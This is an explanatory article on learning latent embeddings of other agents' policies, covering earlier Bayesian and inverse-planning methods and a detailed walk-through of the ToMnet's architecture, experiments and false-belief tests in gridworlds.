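# Learning latent representations of other agents' policies with neural encoders

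## The problem of modelling an agent from its behaviour

Agent modelling is the area of artificial intelligence concerned with predicting what another decision-maker will do from its past behaviour. That decision-maker may be a person, a robot or a program, and the predictor usually cannot observe its internal workings. Much of the early work came out of chess and similar games, so the older name, opponent modelling, is still used even when the other agent is a teammate. Over the past decade researchers have increasingly used neural networks, which compress the observed behaviour into a short vector (a list of numbers) that is then used to make predictions.

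A cook who starts a shift beside a stranger also has to predict another agent's behaviour from a few observations. Within minutes, the cook sees the stranger wipe the board after every onion, plate the fish before the sauce is ready and reach past the nearest pan for a heavier one. From these moves, the cook must guess, for example, whether the stranger will clear the sink unasked or take the next order. Experience in many kitchens makes the guess possible, because it teaches the cook roughly how other cooks differ and which early moves reveal those differences.

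### Terms and the general recipe

An agent is anything that takes actions in an environment based on what it observes. It picks actions according to its policy, π(a|o), which gives the probability of taking action a given observation o. An episode is one run of a task from start to end, such as one dinner service. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations (or states of the world) and actions from one stretch of behaviour. Under partial observability, an agent sees only part of the state of the world. For example, a cook at the stove cannot see into the cold store.

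*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) treats an agent's reward function and field of view as properties of the agent, whereas the standard formalism assigns them to the environment. Two agents in the same maze can therefore be rewarded for reaching different objects and see different amounts of the maze. The observer, which is the network or agent that builds the model, receives the modelled agent's trajectories but not its reward function, policy or name. Some observers only watch, while others belong to an agent that researchers train to act alongside the modelled agent.

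*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function from some part of the interaction history to a prediction about the other agent. Learned models split this function into an encoder, which turns one or more trajectories into a vector z, called the policy embedding, and a decoder, which uses z to predict what the modelled agent does, sees or achieves.

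1. Collect trajectories from many agents whose policies differ.
2. Pass some of one agent's behaviour through the encoder to obtain z.
3. Give z to the decoder and have it predict behaviour that the encoder did not receive. If the target is the next action, training adjusts both networks to reduce −log π̂(a|o, z), where π̂ is the predicted policy and a is the action that the agent really took.
4. Keep the encoder, so that the trajectories of a new agent yield a z that stands for that agent in later predictions or decisions.

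Training makes z encode whatever lowers the prediction error across the agents in the training set, so its individual numbers have no predefined meaning. Before the observer has seen a new agent act, its best prediction is an average over the training agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore compare the trained weights to a Bayesian prior and the embedding of a particular agent to a posterior. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes feeding a compact vector of this kind into the controlled agent's policy as a popular approach.

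### The methods that came before

The most direct way to model a stranger is to write down the candidates beforehand. Type-based reasoning starts from a list of complete behaviours, called types, which an expert writes by hand or a program extracts from old records. Bayes' rule then moves belief towards the types that predicted the observed actions best:

P(type | history) ∝ P(type) × the product, over all past steps, of the probability that the type gave to the action observed

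Suppose the newcomer in the kitchen considers two types equally likely. The tidy type washes a returned plate at once with probability 0.8, and the other type does so with probability 0.1. Seeing one plate washed at once raises the probability of the tidy type from 0.5 to 0.89, and seeing a second raises it to 0.98. Albrecht and Stone say the method is useful because of this speed, since learning a policy from scratch can take many observations.

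Updating the belief takes little computation if the list is short, but choosing actions based on it takes a lot. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) analyse a planning procedure that expands a tree of possible futures, and its running time grows exponentially with factors such as the number of players and actions. They prove that the predictions eventually become correct, provided that the true type is on the list, that it starts with a positive probability and that the other player keeps to one type. Even then, the observer may never learn which type it faces. In one of their examples, two types both answer cooperation with cooperation, but after a defection one starts defecting forever with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once the player has started defecting forever, both types predict every later move perfectly,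 so further evidence can't distinguish them. The posterior only ranks the listed types against one another, so it doesn't show whether the true type is missing from the list. Albrecht and Stone point out that a type can receive all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns high reward. Unlike a table of habits, a reward function carries over to situations the observer has never seen. The method has to assume something about how well the agent pursues its reward, usually that it acts optimally or with a simple form of random error. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, object that such models do not properly account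 for people's limited information, time and mental capacity. Most versions must also solve the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward function and every possible starting state. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, judge this to be too much computation for an observer that has to keep up with events in a complex domain.

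Bayesian theory of mind adds beliefs to the account. (Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for the capacity to attribute mental states to others.) The modeller first writes a planner that runs forwards, from a goal g and a belief b to an action a. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a compact version:

P(a | b, g) ∝ exp(−β × C)

Here C is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching g that starts with a, given what the agent believes, and an agent with a larger β errs less. Bayes' rule is then used to infer the agent's goals and beliefs from its observed actions. In a well-known experiment that Mao and colleagues describe, an agent walks across a campus where food trucks may stand in two places, one of them out of sight. The model infers from the path alone which truck the agent prefers and what the agent expected to find in the hidden place.

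The same computation is also called Bayesian inverse planning. It is computationally demanding because the observer must simulate plans for each possible goal, and planning is itself often intractable, as *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduce the computation by modelling an agent that searches only a little way ahead, acts, and searches again. Their observer keeps a small set of weighted guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, and extends a plan only when the agent has gone past the end of it. On many test domains, this method needed orders of magnitude less computation than a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, and it could recover the goal even from plans that had failed.

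Someone still has to supply the model of the world, the possible goals and the planner. *AutoToM* (2025) automates part of this work by proposing a model for each question and revising it. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, still consider dependence on hand-specified models the main weakness of the approach, because its accuracy can fall when real behaviour violates the models' assumptions. They also credit the approach with keeping beliefs and desires as separate variables, which most learned encoders don't do, so one can change a belief by hand and compute what the agent would do instead.

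### Paying for inference in advance

All of these methods repeat their heavy computation for each agent. Amortised inference moves most of that computation into training. A network learns from many examples to give in one pass the answer that Bayesian inference would otherwise compute case by case. Rabinowitz and colleagues used amortised inference for their observer, the ToMnet, because the ToMnet has to work while the agent is still acting.

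The savings are largest when agents reason about each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists two main difficulties in opponent modelling: this recursion, where you predict what another agent will do given what it thinks you will do, and the fact that other agents' policies keep changing. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, measured how much amortisation helps. In their construction game, Alice wants to put two particular blocks out of ten next to each other, which makes 45 possible goals, and Bob is either helping or hindering her. Neither knows what the other wants. To infer Bob's aim, an observer must work out what Bob thinks Alice's goal is, and exact inference has to examine 90 combinations. Jha and colleagues trained a network to propose likely goals for Alice and had a planner evaluate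 only those. With six sampled hypotheses, accuracy was comparable to that of exact inference. The network alone identified the right goal only about 17 per cent of the time, so it was useful for proposing candidates but too inaccurate to replace the planner. In a driving simulation, nine hypotheses did about as well as the full 72.

For comparison, Jha and colleagues trained a ToMnet without a planner, and it did clearly worse than the planner-based method in both domains. In the driving task it never correctly predicted that a driver would honk to warn another. The test was hard for a purely learned observer, though, because the simulated players chose their actions by exact nested inference and the planner-based method started with the right model of them. Later work has tried to use the planner only in training. MindZero, a 2026 system that *Who Knows What* (2026) summarises, uses a planner's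 estimates of how likely each action is to train a model that then infers mental states in a single pass.

Amortisation also requires a lot of data. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that the ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. A learned observer also still relies on assumptions about agents, but it absorbs them from the agents in its training set, which makes them harder to inspect than the assumptions a Bayesian modeller writes into the planner.

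### Explicit and implicit models

An agent can adapt to others without a separate model of them. A recurrent policy, a policy network with a memory of the episode so far, may learn to respond differently to a cautious partner and a reckless one because doing so earns more reward. Albrecht and Stone call this implicit modelling and contrast it with explicit modelling, in which a separate component makes predictions about the other agent. Researchers can inspect an explicit model directly and combine it with different planners. Implicit modelling may exploit the connection between modelling and planning more naturally, since a single process does both.

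Early deep-learning systems differed on whether to model the opponent explicitly. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) added a second network to a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action. The second network turned hand-picked features of the opponent, such as how often it had made each kind of move, into a hidden vector that the Q-network used to value its own actions. By default, the vector was not trained to predict the opponent. They tested the design on a small soccer game against a scripted player that attacked in some games and only defended in others. An ordinary Q-network, which treated the opponent as part of the environment, earned an average reward of 0.616, while two versions of the new design earned 0.660 and 0.675. The new design did better when the opponent attacked but very slightly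 worse when it defended. Training the vector to also predict the opponent's next action raised the weaker version's reward to 0.672 but lowered the stronger version's to 0.664, which left it unclear whether an explicit model helped.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, inferred the other player's goal directly, without an encoder. Their agent's policy takes a goal as one of its inputs. To interpret another player's move, the agent runs this policy from the other player's position and adjusts the assumed goal, typically in ten small steps per move, until the observed action becomes likely. They tested the method on a game in which two players collect coins of three colours. Each player has a secret colour, and both do best by collecting the two secret colours and leaving the third alone. The method beat both an adaptation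 of He and colleagues' network and an agent with no model of its partner. The method assumes that the other player acts as the agent itself would with the same goal, which is reasonable for two copies of one program but much less so for unrelated agents. It also repeats its search at every move, whereas an encoder would need a single pass.

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later compared a recurrent policy with and without an explicit encoder and decoder in three simulated environments. The version with the encoder and decoder earned more reward in all three. Only that version received the other agents' observations and actions as training targets, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information rather than from modelling the agents explicitly.

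### What an embedding might carry

An embedding could improve predictions for quite different reasons. It might encode the agent's identity (which of the known agents it is), its behaviour (how it tends to act across situations), or its goals and beliefs.

In a familiar kitchen, a newcomer who learns that the stranger is Maria also learns how she works and what she is making, so these are hard to tell apart. The difference appears when the cook is someone nobody has met. A name is then no help, even if the cook has exactly Maria's habits. Papoudakis and colleagues found something similar when they trained an observer only to identify the other agent's policy. It achieved nearly the same return as their full model in an environment where the policies were sharply distinct, but a lower return in the two environments where it could not tell the policies apart.

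Similarly, an observer can predict a habit without knowing its purpose. A cook who opens the left-hand cupboard every evening may want the flour, or may wrongly believe that the salt is there. An observer that predicts the cupboard will be right in both cases until somebody moves the flour. Doering and colleagues state that any finite stretch of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states, and that recordings of real behaviour don't include labels for the true one. Without such labels, they argue, nobody can distinguish a network that infers beliefs and desires from one that has learned something merely correlated with them. They therefore ran their experiments in a simulator, where they set each agent's beliefs and preferences themselves.

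## How the ToMnet builds a model of an agent

Rabinowitz and colleagues also ran their experiments in a simulator, so they knew each agent's goals and how much of its surroundings it could see. The ToMnet received only recordings of behaviour. The agents moved around gridworlds, small mazes of 11 × 11 squares. At each step an agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay where it was. Every maze held four objects of different colours, and stepping onto one consumed it and ended the episode.

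The ToMnet consists of three neural networks trained together. The character net summarises the agent's past episodes, the mental state net summarises the current episode so far, and the prediction net uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. The first two networks are separate because some information about an agent stays useful across episodes and some is useful only within one. For example, an agent's preference for the pink object lasts from one maze to the next, but whether it has already searched the top-left corner matters only until the episode ends. Rabinowitz and colleagues assume that agents carry no memory over between episodes.

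### One training example

Take an agent that prefers the pink object. The training program draws four past episodes of this agent, each in its own maze, and one current episode in another maze.

Each moment of a past episode reaches the character net as a stack of 11 × 11 grids: one marks the walls, one marks the agent, and one marks each object. Five more grids encode the agent's action, with the same value copied to every square. A convolutional network, the type often used for images, processes each moment separately and averages the result over the board. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, then reads these results in order and outputs eight numbers for the whole episode. The character net does the same for the other three episodes, using the same weights, and adds up the four vectors:

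e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + f(τ₃) + f(τ₄)

Here τ₁ to τ₄ are the past trajectories and f is the learned network. A sum doesn't depend on the order of the episodes and works for any number of them. It can also reflect how much evidence there is, because four episodes that each produce the same vector add up to a vector four times as long. With no past episodes, e_char is zero.

The training program cuts the current episode at a random moment. The mental state net processes everything before the cut and produces e_mental, which has 32 numbers for each of the maze's 121 squares, or 3,872 in all. Because e_mental keeps the layout of the maze, it can record where things happened, which would be hard to do with only eight numbers. In the general design, the mental state net also takes e_char as an input, so the same few steps can produce a different e_mental for different agents.

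The prediction net copies e_char onto every square, stacks it with e_mental and the state of the maze at the cut, and passes everything through another convolutional network. Separate final layers then make the predictions, and each prediction adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

- **Next action:** L_action = −log π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental), where x is the state at the cut and a is the action that the agent took.
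- **Objects consumed by the end of the episode:** L_consumption = −Σ_k log p(c_k | x, e_char, e_mental), where c_k records whether or not the agent consumed object k.
- **Future occupancy of squares:** L_SR = −Σ_γ Σ_s SR_γ(s) log ŜR_γ(s), where SR_γ(s) measures how much the agent went on to occupy square s, and ŜR_γ(s) is the predicted value.

SR stands for successor representation. *Predictive representations* (2024) defines it as the expected discounted future occupancy of each state under a given policy, which means roughly how much time the agent will spend there, with later visits counting for less. It depends heavily on the policy. In a maze example from the same review, one square has an expected occupancy of 0.16 for an agent that wanders at random and 0.66 for an agent that takes the shortest path to a goal. Rabinowitz and colleagues calculate the target from what the agent did after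 the cut:

SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) × the sum of γ^Δt over all future steps Δt at which the agent is on square s

The constant Z makes the values for all the squares add up to 1. The discount factor γ takes the values 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which give a visit ten steps ahead weights of 0.001, 0.35 and 0.90 respectively. The ToMnet therefore has to predict both the next couple of moves and most of the remaining route.

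Training adjusts all three networks together, using loss terms that are weighted equally and averaged over a batch of 16 agents. Most experiments used 2 million batches, or 32 million examples, the figure in Jara-Ettinger's comparison with infants. All three prediction targets come from recorded behaviour, so nobody has to label the agent's goal.

### Why training produces something like Bayesian inference

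Each training example gives the ToMnet a different small learning problem, which is to predict what an agent will do next from a few episodes of its behavior. An ordinary supervised network, by contrast, could learn to predict one agent from many recordings of it. Training improves the ToMnet's ability to solve such problems, which is why Rabinowitz and colleagues call it meta-learning, or learning to learn. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a new agent changes only the embeddings.

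The comparison of the weights to a prior and the embedding to a posterior follows from the loss. Let D be the behaviour that the ToMnet has received, and let p(a|D) be the probability that an agent from the training population takes action a after producing D. If the network predicts the distribution q, its expected loss is

E[−log q(a)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of p, is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p, and it is zero only when they are equal. The best prediction is therefore p(a|D). This is the posterior predictive distribution, an average over all the policies the agent might have, weighted by how common each policy is and how well it explains D. Reducing the prediction error pushes the network towards this average, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

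*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) sets out the same argument and its conditions. The network must be large enough to express the exact answer, and no known theorem guarantees that training will reach it, though in practice trained networks often come close. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using ten prediction tasks with known Bayesian solutions. In one, a small LSTM network received draws from an unknown distribution over three outcomes and predicted the next draw. Its predictions after training were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones. The researchers could also translate the Bayesian predictor's internal state into the network's and back with little error, which suggests that the two states contain similar information. However, the tasks had to be simple enough to solve exactly, so the result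 is weaker evidence about networks that model complicated agents.

### Random agents

The first ToMnet experiment was simple enough that the network's predictions could be compared with the exact answer. Each agent ignored the maze and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities with a single parameter, α. When α is 0.01, a typical agent takes the same action almost every time, while at α = 3 its actions are much more mixed. They call the agents drawn using the same α a species.

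"Machine Theory of Mind" trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species. Each ToMnet received between zero and ten of an agent's past episodes, each only one move long, and predicted the agent's first move in a new maze. These ToMnets had no mental state net because the agents had no changing state to track.

For this problem the posterior predictive distribution has a short formula. If an observer has seen N moves, n of which were a particular action, the probability that the next move is that action is

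(n + α) / (N + 5α)

The parameter α acts as the number of imaginary sightings of each action that the observer starts with. When α = 3, these total 15, so one real move changes the observer's prediction little. When α = 0.01, they total only 0.05, so one real move almost completely determines the prediction.

| What the observer has seen | Prediction if α = 0.01 | Prediction if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
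| Nothing | 0.20 for each action | 0.20 for each action |
| One move left | 0.96 for left | 0.25 for left |
| Five moves, all left | 0.99 for left | 0.40 for left |
| One move left | 0.01 for each other action | 0.19 for each other action |

The ToMnet learned to approximate this rule. It also predicted new agents better when they came from the species it had trained on, as one would expect if the weights hold a prior. Under the exact rule, a wrong prior can greatly increase the expected loss. Suppose an observer that assumes α = 0.01 sees one move by an agent from the α = 3 species. Its expected loss on the next move is 3.50, compared with 1.60 for an observer with the right prior and 1.61 for one that gives every action a probability of 0.2. The loss is so high because the observer gives the four actions it hasn't seen a total probability of about 0.04, and the agent will take one of them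 three times in four. Assuming α = 3 for an agent from the α = 0.01 species increases the loss by less, from 0.21 to 1.40.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained one ToMnet on both species together. The exact solution now requires inferring the species as well as the individual. If the two species are equally common, one move doesn't help identify the agent's species, and the predicted probability that it will repeat the move is 0.61, halfway between the values for the separate species, 0.96 and 0.25. The probability that the agent comes from the α = 0.01 species rises to 0.79 if it repeats the move and falls to 0.05 if it makes a different one. The ToMnet learned the division into two species and adjusted its predictions accordingly.

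For the random agents, e_char had only two dimensions. When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted it, the agents spread out in different directions according to their most frequent action. The exact formula uses only the counts of each action. The researchers describe the result as unsurprising, but it shows that the embedding can hold the relevant summary of an agent's behaviour. These agents, however, had no goals to infer.

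### Agents that pursue goals

The next agents could see the whole maze and planned the best route for their own reward function. Almost all of an agent's reward came from one favourite object. Each move reduced the reward by 0.01 and each bump into a wall reduced it by 0.05, so the agents usually took a short path to that object.

In one version, the ToMnet received a single complete past episode of an agent and predicted the agent's behaviour at the start of a new maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues report, with an example, that its predictions of the next action, the object consumed and the squares occupied qualitatively matched the true behaviour.

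In a harder version of the task, the ToMnet received only one moment from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved as the number of moments grew, but even with none, when it had to rely on its prior alone, it did better than chance. For instance, it predicted that agents would move away from corners and that an agent with only one object within reach would consume it. The second prediction held even when the agent disliked the object, since consuming it ended the episode and avoided the penalty for further moves.

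When e_char had two dimensions, agents with the same favourite object clustered together. This was partly expected, because one of the training targets was the object consumed, but the clusters also appeared when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the ToMnet to predict only the next action. Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, no part of the network had to output a reward function. The embedding encoded the favourite object because it helped predict the agent's moves.

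They then made a fifth of the agents greedy by raising the penalty for each move to 0.5. A three-step detour then loses more reward than any object gives, so these agents generally went for the closest object. An observer that sees an agent walk past a nearby object to reach a distant orange one can be fairly sure that it prefers orange. An agent that takes the closest object is harder to interpret, because it may be greedy or may prefer that object. If the closest of the four objects is an ordinary agent's favourite a quarter of the time, and a greedy agent always takes the closest, one such episode raises the probability that the agent is greedy from 0.2 to 0.5.

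The ToMnet's predictions had the same asymmetry. When an agent had walked a long way to the orange object, the ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in a new maze. When an agent had walked a short way to the green object, the ToMnet predicted that it would mostly consume whatever was nearby. The ToMnet distinguished a strong preference from an unwillingness to walk, but only in a population where each agent had a pronounced form of one or the other.

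### Three species of trained agents

All of these agents followed rules that the researchers had written. To get less predictable agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained neural networks to act in the mazes by deep reinforcement learning. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal square and another 1 for consuming its preferred object. Consuming any other object ended the episode without a reward, so the best plan was to visit the subgoal first.

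The species differed in what they could see and remember. Blind agents observed only their own last action and reward, but had a memory. Sighted agents observed a window of 5 × 5 squares around themselves, and came in two versions, with and without a memory. The ToMnet observed the whole maze but received no label for the agent's species.

According to the main text, the ToMnet was trained on 120 agents and then tested on 120 new ones. Each set had three species, four preferred objects and ten networks with different random starting points. In the appendices, Rabinowitz and colleagues explain that most of these agents were modified copies. For each species, they trained 33 networks, kept the 20 that earned the most reward, and assigned ten to the training set and ten to the test set. They then made four agents from each network by swapping the input channels that represent the objects. For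 example, a network that has learned to seek the blue object will seek the pink one if the pink one appears in the blue channel.

Each set of 120 agents therefore comes from 30 separately trained networks. The test still uses new agents, because no network appears in both sets. But it covers fewer than 120 independent ways of behaving, and the selection by reward removed the least successful networks. The swap should make no difference for the blind agents, since they never receive the object channels.

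To measure what each part of the ToMnet contributed, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained versions without the character net, without the mental state net and without either. They also took the trained networks and shuffled the embeddings within a batch, so that the prediction net received an embedding that belonged to a different agent. The losses on the test agents were as follows, with lower numbers being better:

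| Version of the ToMnet | Next action | Objects consumed | Future squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both nets | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both nets, e_char shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both nets, e_mental shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both nets, both shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

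An action loss of 1.12 corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 0.33 for the true action, and a loss of 0.73 corresponds to about 0.48. The character net accounted for nearly all the improvement in predicting which objects the agent would consume, and adding the mental state net lowered that loss only from 0.16 to 0.14. For predicting the next action, adding the mental state net lowered the loss more, from 0.86 to 0.73. This fits the reason for having two nets, since preferences last and the next step depends more on what has just happened. The table doesn't include variation between training runs, so I would not rely on the smallest differences.

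Shuffling the embeddings shows how heavily the prediction net relies on them. With another agent's e_char, the net assigned high probability to the wrong actions, and the action loss rose to 1.69, worse than the 1.61 from giving all five actions equal probability. Shuffling e_mental raised the loss less, even though it also gave the prediction net a map of the wrong maze. The test shows that e_char contains information specific to the agent but doesn't identify that information.

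The ToMnet's predicted routes give some indication of how it models an agent. After observing a blind agent, it predicted that the agent would continue until it hit a wall and then turn. It predicted that sighted agents without a memory would consume objects as they came across them, and that those with a memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

### Making the embedding readable

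With these agents, a two-dimensional e_char trained poorly. Eight dimensions worked, but Rabinowitz and colleagues could find little structure in the resulting embeddings. They suggest this was likely because the prediction net was fairly deep, so it could decode a tangled embedding, and because the loss did not encourage a compact or orderly one.

They solved the problem with a method that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, had developed for classifiers. The aim is a representation Z that retains as much information as possible about the target Y and as little as possible about the input X:

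maximise I(Z, Y) − β I(Z, X)

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the price of keeping information about the input. Neither quantity is easy to compute for a neural network, so Alemi and colleagues derived a bound that a network can optimise. In the ToMnet's case, the character net no longer outputs eight fixed numbers. It outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension, and the prediction net receives a random sample from the resulting bell curves. The loss gains a penalty for e_char:

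β × KL(q(e_char | past episodes) ‖ N(0, 1))

Here q is the distribution that the character net outputs, and N(0, 1) is a standard normal distribution in every dimension. For one dimension the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). A dimension that ignores the agent can have μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its divergence is zero, but it supplies only noise. A dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 carries fairly precise information about the agent and has a divergence of 2.32. At β = 0.01 that adds 0.023 to the loss, so training keeps the information only if it reduces the prediction loss by at least that much.

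If the penalty weight β is too high, the representation loses useful information. When Alemi and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, a β of 0.001 reduced the error from 1.38 to 1.13 per cent, but above about 0.01 the error rose sharply because the representation could no longer distinguish ten digits. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised β gradually from zero to 0.01 over 500,000 training steps. They applied the same kind of penalty to e_mental.

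Four of the eight dimensions of e_char then reverted to the standard normal distribution. Of the other four, two separated the species and two separated the preferred objects. For blind agents, the dimensions for the preferred object also stayed at the standard normal distribution, because a blind agent's behaviour doesn't reveal a preference. The penalty explains why unused dimensions reverted to that distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that each remaining dimension will correspond to something a person would recognise, so the clear division here is a finding about this population of agents.

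The plot also showed that the sighted agents without a memory formed two clusters, which Rabinowitz and colleagues hadn't known about. To find out what distinguished them, the researchers gave the prediction net the average embedding of each cluster and compared the predicted moves in the same mazes. One group explored anticlockwise and the other clockwise. The agents had learned to follow either the right wall or the left wall, the two classic ways of getting through a maze without memory. The test set included only ten separately trained networks of this species, too few to show much about how common each habit is. But nobody had labelled the habits or designed them into the agents, so this is good evidence that an embedding can capture how an agent behaves as well as which object it prefers.

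### Limits and later use of the design

Rabinowitz and colleagues used gridworlds because they are easy to control, and left three-dimensional and other richer environments to later work. They also gave the ToMnet a view of the whole maze, whereas people often have to work out what someone else knows that they don't. The same conditions held in their experiments on false beliefs. The ToMnet only watched the agents and had no decisions to make, and the agents couldn't react to it. The architecture may also have had room for improvement, since the researchers chose settings that looked sensible and did not tune them systematically.

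*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) puts the design inside an agent that works in a team. It keeps the character, mental state and prediction nets, but trains them on a team member's partial observations. Both embeddings have eight numbers, so e_mental is no longer a map. The nets also receive the controlled agent's own profile, a list of what it is rewarded for, because its teammates' behaviour depends on how it acts. The prediction net estimates the teammate's next action, statistics of its future behaviour, and whether each of its reward weights is positive, negative or zero. Training the net to estimate these signs requires the true weights, which the simulator supplies.

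Sequeira and colleagues also average the vectors from past episodes instead of adding them, to allow for different numbers of episodes. An average stays on the same scale, but it can hide how much evidence there is. One episode and five identical ones give the same average, although in the random-agent example with α = 3 they should lead to predictions of 0.25 and 0.40.

The embeddings then go to a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to generate a plan. Sequeira and colleagues tested the system in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents prepare soups and earn 20 points for each one they serve. Given four recordings of earlier games with the same kind of teammate, the agent averaged 23.5 points. The same type of planner averaged 14.2 when it used only the agent's own profile, without the embeddings. Pairs of agents that had trained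 together by reinforcement learning reached 42.0.

Without earlier recordings, the agent had to compute e_char from the first 100 steps of the current game, and its advantage disappeared. It averaged 12.5 points, against 14.2 for the planner with only the profile, a difference within the margin of error. Sequeira and colleagues point out that they had always trained the system with four past episodes. They recommend varying the number and sometimes providing none, as Rabinowitz and colleagues had done in their experiments with random and goal-seeking agents.

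Other researchers have kept less of the original ToMnet. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022) replaces the character vector with weights that are computed from past behaviour and directly change how the prediction net works. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) cites the ToMnet as a precedent but trains its own network to predict labelled intentions, such as picking up an onion.

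Doering and colleagues keep separate encoders for past episodes and the current trajectory. Their model turns the past episodes into explicit estimates of which of 24 destinations the agent prefers and which it believes are open. The part that predicts the agent's destination receives those estimates and an embedding of the current trajectory, but not the embeddings of past episodes. A researcher can therefore change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes, which the ToMnet's e_char offers no direct way to do.

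## Whether the observer represents false beliefs

The ToMnet has no separate component for representing an agent's beliefs, but some of the agents it predicts can be wrong about where things are. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore used a version of a well-known test from child psychology to check whether its predictions account for these mistakes.

In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. A child who says "the basket" has distinguished Sally's false belief from the marble's actual location. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), children start to pass at around four to six years old.

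The test uses a false belief because a true one would prove little. If two chimpanzees both know where the food is, one can use its own knowledge to predict what the other will do, without attributing any knowledge to it. The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman each raised this problem in 1978. Dennett suggested letting a chimpanzee watch an experimenter leave a key in one box and someone else secretly move it to another. But the chimpanzee needed a way to show which box it expected the experimenter to open. Later researchers measured where apes and infants looked in anticipation. The basic ToMnet can't report beliefs either, so Rabinowitz and colleagues examined its predictions of behaviour.

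### The test in a gridworld

The false-belief experiments used the subgoal mazes from the experiment with trained agents. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four other objects instantly changed places at random with probability 0.1. The main experiment used the sighted agents with a memory. These agents saw a 5 × 5 window, so they could notice a change only within two squares of themselves. A swap entirely outside that window did not affect the agent's next move.

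Suppose an agent saw the blue object on its left before walking to the subgoal. Swaps are rare, so the object is at least 90 per cent likely to still be there, and going back there is sensible. If a swap has happened out of sight, the agent sets off because of a false belief and corrects its route later.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others. Its input showed the whole maze, including the swaps that the agents missed, so to predict well it had to disregard information that the agents lacked.

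In one scenario, the researchers forced an agent along a fixed path past its preferred blue object and on to the subgoal. They could hide the swap from the agent by making the path longer. They measured how much, in relative terms, a swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back. This probability dropped sharply after a visible swap and stayed the same after a hidden one, and the ToMnet predicted both results.

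They also tested swaps in ordinary mazes. They let each agent play until it reached the subgoal and kept the episodes in which it had seen its preferred object on the way. For each episode they calculated the agent's next-move probabilities with a swap (P) and without one (Q), and compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence, measured in bits, is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If an agent would go left with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1, and a swap reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.53. The researchers preferred this measure to the ordinary KL divergence, which can become very large when one policy gives almost no probability to an action that the other often takes.

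They then calculated the same divergence for the ToMnet's predicted policies. The predictions changed a lot after swaps near the agent and only a little after distant ones. The agents' own sensitivity ended at the edge of their window, but the ToMnet's declined gradually with distance, so it overestimated how much agents would react to swaps they couldn't see. It correctly predicted that even a hidden swap would change the agent's route over a longer period.

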